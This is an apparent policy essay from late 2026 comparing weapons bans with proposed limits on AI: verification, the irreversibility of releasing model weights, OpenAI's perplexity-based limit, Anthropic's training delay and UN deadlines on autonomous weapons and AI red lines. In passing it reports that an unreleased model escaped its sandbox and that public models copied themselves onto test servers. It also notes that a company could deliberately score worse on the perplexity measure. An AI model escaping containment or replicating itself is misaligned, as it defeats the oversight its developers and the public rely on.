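The ban on chemical weapons is the clearest case of a prohibition that came long after deployment. All the main armies used gas in the First World War, but states did not agree to give up the weapons themselves until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The states that declared stockpiles then destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States finished last, in 2023.

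Several things made the ban on chemical weapons possible. Gas had disappointed many generals, because the wind could blow it back and soldiers with masks could survive it. The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest stockpiles, but they could deter each other with nuclear weapons instead. Iraq's attacks in the 1980s were a reminder of what gas did to people, and the end of the Cold War made inspections acceptable. Mines and cluster munitions followed a similar course. Their victims helped campaigners, and many armies concluded that they could manage without the weapons.

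Owners can therefore give up weapons they have used for decades, which contradicts the strongest version of the closing-window argument. But in these cases, many owners had come to value the weapon less or had a replacement for it. Ukraine's experience so far suggests that armies are coming to value autonomous drones more. A ban might become possible later if cheap countermeasures made the drones useless or an accident frightened the armies that own them, but campaigners can't plan on either.

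The intermediate-range missile treaty shows that states can also give up weapons they still value if inspectors can verify compliance. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but their methods do not produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

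Fujimoto and Benz conclude that the time for arms control on AI may not have come. Governments are still working out what they want from the technology, which is digital, mostly in private hands and liable to change during a negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, meaning exchanges of information that reduce mistrust without limiting anything. An early ban may forbid the wrong thing, but waiting has a drawback for AI capabilities that it never had for gas.

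### Can anyone recall a public model?

Weapons inspectors can watch a shell being taken apart, and its owner needs a factory to replace it. An AI model is a file that can be copied, and nobody could verify that everyone told to delete it had done so. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent of them deleted it, 100 copies would remain, and any one of them could be used to replace all the deleted copies within hours.

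Hardware limits would not help much with smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the public models that copied itself in the 2026 tests, has about 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes and fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the strictest so far, would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. It would also let people keep using existing models.

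Public AI models are more like the knowledge behind chemical weapons than the weapons themselves. Chemists have known how to make mustard gas since the nineteenth century, and the Chemical Weapons Convention works by controlling ingredients and factories, not that knowledge. Governments could similarly control what someone would need to misuse a public model, such as laboratory equipment to make a biological weapon or rented servers to run many copies of the model. They could also stop companies from hosting the most dangerous models. These measures would make misuse harder, but the capability would remain publicly available, and unlike a recipe, a model can act on the knowledge it contains.

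The chance to prohibit a model with public weights ends permanently on the day of release. If a model stays on its developer's servers and its weights have not been stolen, the developer can switch it off in an afternoon. The obstacles to withdrawing it are customers, revenue and rivals, as they were for the owners of older weapons. A company might give up a particular model quite readily once it has a better one, but it would be much less willing to give up the capability, which the better model will also have.

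Publishing a model's weights is the one step that nobody can reverse, so a red line on self-replication or on help with biological weapons would have to apply before developers take it. For the same reason, if governments cannot agree on a full prohibition in time, requiring tests before publication would preserve more of their future choices than most other partial measures.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

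In the second half of 2026, AI companies began trying to slow down. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra the following month. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

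OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed something closer to a red line. According to *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026), developers would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Finke examined this kind of conditional prohibition for governments.

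A common limit needs a common measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

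A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI published its own internal scores to start the process, although this showed competitors where it stood.

A limit on perplexity would account for gains in efficiency, unlike the caps on computing power that Finke and MIRI favour. Companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed cap permits steadily better models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric for limits.

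Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but raises two problems, one of which is that the score covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that teaches it to reason and act. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have stopped the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, which was much better at difficult tasks. The measure may be more useful now, because pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

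The other problem is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "landmine" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1 in 100, while another splits it into "land" and "mine" and gives each 1 in 10. Both give the word the same probability, but their perplexities on it are 100 and 10. Measuring per character would remove this distortion but not the effect of different training data. A company that wanted to stay under the limit could also find ways to get a worse score.

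Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field would agree to common limits. Fauchet replies, persuasively, that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, and wants companies to take an agreement to Washington, Beijing and Brussels. Even a binding limit would probably allow everything already in use, because companies are unlikely to propose a limit that their current products exceed. It could still leave room to prohibit future capabilities.

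### What six weeks of delay would buy

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

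As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to set the period at 60 to 90 days at first and allow an agency to lengthen it.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the effects, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effects on superintelligence.

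| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| Longer wait for every new model | With 60 to 90 days, about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | With 60 days, 126 days later |

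A six-week delay sets the company back only a few days because the rest of its research continues in the meantime. The waiting period has more effect because it recurs with each new model, but its effect is limited since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both groups used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland says the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain and thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

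If the pause hardly slowed dangerous capabilities, it should hardly have reduced the company's lead either, so the delay was a smaller sacrifice than Amodei suggested. That also makes it easier for rivals to copy. Amodei relies on such copying and calls it a "race to the top", in which companies adopt one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. There are some signs of this. Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Pachocki linked to that essay when proposing a shared measure. But OpenAI had already paused its training in August, so it is hard to say who followed whom.

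The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe course is to stop. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are large.

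The main disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before the critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Even on these estimates, none of the measures in the table would gain that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland therefore recommends pausing AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Under his plan, if China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

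## Deadlines and partial results

If delay makes a prohibition harder to win, campaigners have reason to set a deadline. António Guterres and the ICRC wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and the organisers of the Global Call wanted an agreement on AI red lines by the end of the same year. By early December governments had concluded neither, though they had produced several smaller results. People who want the prohibitions disagree about how much to welcome these.

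### What a deadline can do

A deadline can force a decision only if missing it has consequences. The GGE's talks would have ended with its mandate in 2026, so the parties to the CCW could not just let the date pass. They argued until after 4 a.m. on the last night, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

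Deadlines also help supporters coordinate, because campaigners, friendly governments and journalists can all apply pressure at the same time. Unlike a call to act "urgently", a deadline makes failure visible, because anyone can check whether a treaty exists on 31 December.

A date set by an outsider can do the second and third of these jobs but not the first. Guterres has no vote in the CCW and cannot order its members to negotiate, so nothing in the convention depended on his date. A date in a mandate applies to the people who do the work, but it can leave room for delay. The parties' 2023 decision, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, asked the GGE to finish "as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025". The group finished in September 2026 without penalty, because the same decision let it keep working into that year.

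Even a firm deadline only forces states to decide something. When the GGE's mandate was about to expire, states chose the easiest option, another mandate.

Dates set by governments that intend to sign have a better record. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy invited other countries to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a mine treaty. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty on cluster munitions by 2008. The participating governments met both deadlines, although no UN mandate had set them. Canada and Norway organised the talks themselves and did not need Russia or the United States to agree.

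### Whether 2026 meant starting or finishing

The weapons deadline called for governments to finish negotiations by 2026, although some accounts say they were only supposed to start by then. The date first appeared in July 2023 in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a United Nations policy brief in which Guterres recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument". On 5 October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly urged world leaders to launch negotiations on a binding instrument "and to conclude such negotiations by 2026" (Guterres and Spoljaric, 2023).

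The confusion probably began that day. The headline of the UN's own announcement, UNODA's *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023), mentions only launching negotiations "as soon as possible". Human Rights Watch's (2023) summary, that states should "negotiate a new international treaty by 2026", could mean either starting or finishing negotiations by then. Whether "by 2026" meant before the year began or before it ended is also unclear, though everyone came to assume the later date. Guterres may have chosen 2026 because the next Review Conference was that year.

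The date gave governments about 41 months, nearly three times as long as the mine treaty took, so it was not absurdly early. In August 2024, after Guterres had repeated the demand, Human Rights Watch (2024) used the date to argue that states needed a new forum because the CCW would not meet it. Deadlines are meant to produce this kind of coordination, but no government acted on it.

On 3 March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the GGE's chair, told Reuters that the deadline would realistically be missed and that it lay outside the remit of the Geneva talks (Le Poidevin). He was right about the remit, because his group was drafting a non-binding text and nobody had asked it to conclude a treaty. As a result, nobody in Geneva was accountable for missing the deadline.

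In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric wanted a completed treaty within about three years. When they renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, they wrote that the year "must mark a turning point" and that "negotiations must begin now", but set no new deadline.

The missed deadline attracted less attention than one might expect. In its report on the November conference, Reuters wrote that supporters had wanted binding rules "within a short timeframe" but did not mention 2026. One news story is weak evidence, but it suggests that a missed deadline embarrasses governments only if someone keeps reminding people of it.

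The campaign did achieve some results in the three years, though none is binding. The GGE produced a report in September and received a new mandate. By Reuters' count, around 100 countries favoured binding rules soon. The UN General Assembly also strengthened its request to the CCW. Its 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asked the CCW to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and the October 2026 version asked it to advance to negotiations.

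### The Global Call's date

The 2026 deadline in the Global Call for AI Red Lines had a technical basis. The Global Call cites an expert forecast that AI systems could become able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027, so an agreement by the end of 2026 would have come just before the median date. The forecast has held up fairly well, since public models were copying themselves onto poorly defended test servers by May 2026.

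Their demand was also ambiguous about whether work on an agreement should start or finish by the end of 2026. The Call's text asks for an agreement that is operational, with enforcement, by then. In their answers to common questions, the organisers suggest much more modest first steps for the same deadline. Somebody could initiate a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could launch treaty negotiations in a joint ministerial statement. These steps were far more realistic, but the text that more than 300 prominent people signed asks for the finished agreement.

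The organisers also proposed several interim steps. States could endorse a first set of red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026. The UN's new scientific panel could publish a brief on which lines are technically clear and verifiable. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could then consult widely and summarise the results in July.

This sequence was sensible, but it relied on meetings that others had called for other purposes. Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part in the Dialogue had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). The panel's 22 November brief was about helping countries build AI capacity, including by testing models in their own languages.

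By early December, governments had not agreed on any list of red lines, and neither of the organisers' two fallback options seems to have been carried out. The closest thing was the Finnish and Norwegian call for human control of frontier AI, which contains no prohibitions and does not open treaty negotiations.

The weapons campaign at least had a conference in November 2026 that was required to make a decision. No institution had to respond to the Global Call, so its deadline could pass without anyone formally refusing.

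### One limit instead of a list

A year after the launch, two of the Global Call's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, published a statement with AI Safety Connect titled "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement" (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). It appeared on 24 September 2026, during the General Assembly. The signatories mentioned the end-2026 deadline in one sentence and did not say whether they expected it to be met.

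They mainly ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They argue that dealing with the other risks takes time, and that self-improving AI would leave institutions even further behind. They also note that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. Governments should use those limits as the starting point for a common threshold that an independent party can verify.

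Three further requests concern enforcement:

- An independent authority should be able to make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even when only the company itself uses them. Governments should also clarify who is liable for harm.
- Auditors should decide what to test and be free to publish what they find.
- Companies should report serious incidents quickly and publicly, and governments should prepare an international response that includes ways to shut systems down.

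The new statement proposes one limit, whereas the Global Call for red lines gives ten examples of possible prohibitions. Red lines are meant to be permanent, but the new limit would end once self-improvement was safe. Most of the remaining text describes supervision, which is closer to the regulated tier for weapons than to the prohibited one. The signatories want governments to open negotiations "now" on thresholds and on an authority to verify them, but they set no end date.

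The logic of this is good, even though it looks like a retreat. A limit on self-improvement would give time for everything else on the original list, and it concerns a few companies rather than every user of AI. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that in July, participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates and others had issued a Rome Declaration that called for preventing fully automated self-improvement if people lack the means to monitor and halt it. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute responded to the Finnish and Norwegian call with the same priority, but in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) he wanted pressure on the companies to limit self-improvement immediately.

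The weak point is the threshold, which the statement does not define. The companies' own limits tend to permit whatever they already do. Independent verification would change who judges whether a company has exceeded its limits, but not the limits themselves.

By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the statement, far fewer than had backed the Global Call at its launch. Four days is a short time to collect signatures, so the gap may be a poor measure of support for the idea.

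### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, two days after the weapons conference ended in Geneva, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

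The summit issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. It is reasonable for poorer countries to want these measures, but they do not restrict AI.

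Guterres separately asked member states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year, backed by independent oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He had already asked for such a framework at the General Assembly in September. In Bridgetown he said it should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do all this themselves.

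The old confusion over whether states were being asked to start or finish the work returned within a day. AFP quoted Guterres asking states to develop the framework within a year, while the UN's news service, in a story republished by allAfrica, quoted him asking them to "begin discussions" on it. He evidently said both. The two requests are compatible, but a government that holds one meeting in 2027 will be able to claim it has met the second.

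Guterres's new deadline has the same weaknesses as his earlier one, and the further problem that he leaves office at the end of December 2026. He said he would advise his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen at the time of the summit, on the importance of controlling AI. The next Secretary-General may well agree, but will have no particular reason to defend a predecessor's deadline. AFP called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI.

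The framework also contains no prohibitions. Guterres told the summit that there is no single model for managing AI risks. That is true of testing and standards, but it doesn't suit red lines, which are supposed to be the same everywhere. He was still firm on weapons, though, and repeated that a machine choosing whom to kill is "absolutely unacceptable".

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, came closest to proposing a red line at the summit. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of sale. A small country could enforce this through its contracts. The switch would protect Barbados from a service it had bought, but it would not meet the Global Call's red line on termination, which requires stopping the model from running elsewhere too.

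### The two deadlines compared

| | Autonomous weapons | AI red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest | An international agreement on red lines, already operational and with enforcement |
| Date | 2026, set by Guterres in July 2023 | End of 2026, set by the Global Call's organisers in September 2025 |
| Body able to decide | The CCW's Review Conference, by consensus. Willing states or the General Assembly could have acted instead. | No body had the task. Willing states or the General Assembly could have taken it up. |
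| Result by early December 2026 | An agreed report and a mandate to draft an instrument, with its legal force undecided | No agreed list. Several non-binding appeals for testing and oversight. |
| Next date | 2028, when the GGE's new mandate ends | None for red lines. Guterres asked for a risk-management framework by about November 2027. |

### Steps or substitutes?

Some people who want binding rules see partial results as steps toward them. In an August paper, the ICRC (2026) argued that more than a decade of discussion had laid the groundwork for regulation, and that the GGE's draft offered a robust framework for a binding instrument. When the group agreed on its report in September, the Dutch foreign minister called it an important step in regulating the weapons (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). A diplomat from a country that favours a treaty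 told Reuters that the November result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Others see partial results as substitutes that relieve pressure. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said in Geneva that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk. Guterres and Spoljaric had asked states in August to "move beyond incremental discussions". The worry is partly about time, but continuing official talks also let governments that oppose a treaty say that the process is working, and give governments that support one less reason to start another process. According to in den Bosch, speaking in March, a breakaway treaty was a risk if the CCW failed to agree. The November mandate reduced that risk, although a breakaway treaty may have been the campaign's best chance of binding law in the near future. Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials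 still think states should be ready to consider a new process, but a government that left now would be leaving talks with two years to run.

Support for negotiations on autonomous weapons grew as the GGE's draft took shape, and the General Assembly's wording became more demanding. This is rough evidence against the claim that agreeing on partial text makes governments complacent.

The claim that it keeps them in the wrong forum fits better, because there was always another meeting to wait for. However, they also stayed because separate negotiations had no host. Both views can be right, since governments have agreed on more text over time but Russia and the United States are no more willing to be bound by it.

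The steps view has some support in AI too. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, and Mottley said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris call, which had begun with six governments earlier that month. He wanted companies to accept its principles before they could sell in participating markets, which would give a voluntary text real force if governments imposed that condition.

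The GGE's report contains narrow prohibitions that later negotiators could strengthen. The Finnish and Norwegian call, the Paris declaration and Guterres's framework contain none, so more signatures on them would not bring governments closer to agreed wording on self-replication or loss of control. These texts could still help with verification. A red line on self-replication would need common tests and independent evaluators, and governments could set up both before they agree on what to forbid.

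The voluntary accord that six American companies signed with President Trump in September looks more like a substitute, since the US government can cite it when other governments ask what it is doing about AI. But the accord cannot be the reason for the American position, because Trump had rejected international control of AI at the UN several days before the signing.

The weapons talks will be a better test in 2028, when governments should have a complete text. If Russia and the United States still refuse to be bound, and the other parties accept another mandate rather than take the text to another forum, it will be much harder to describe the partial results as steps towards a treaty.
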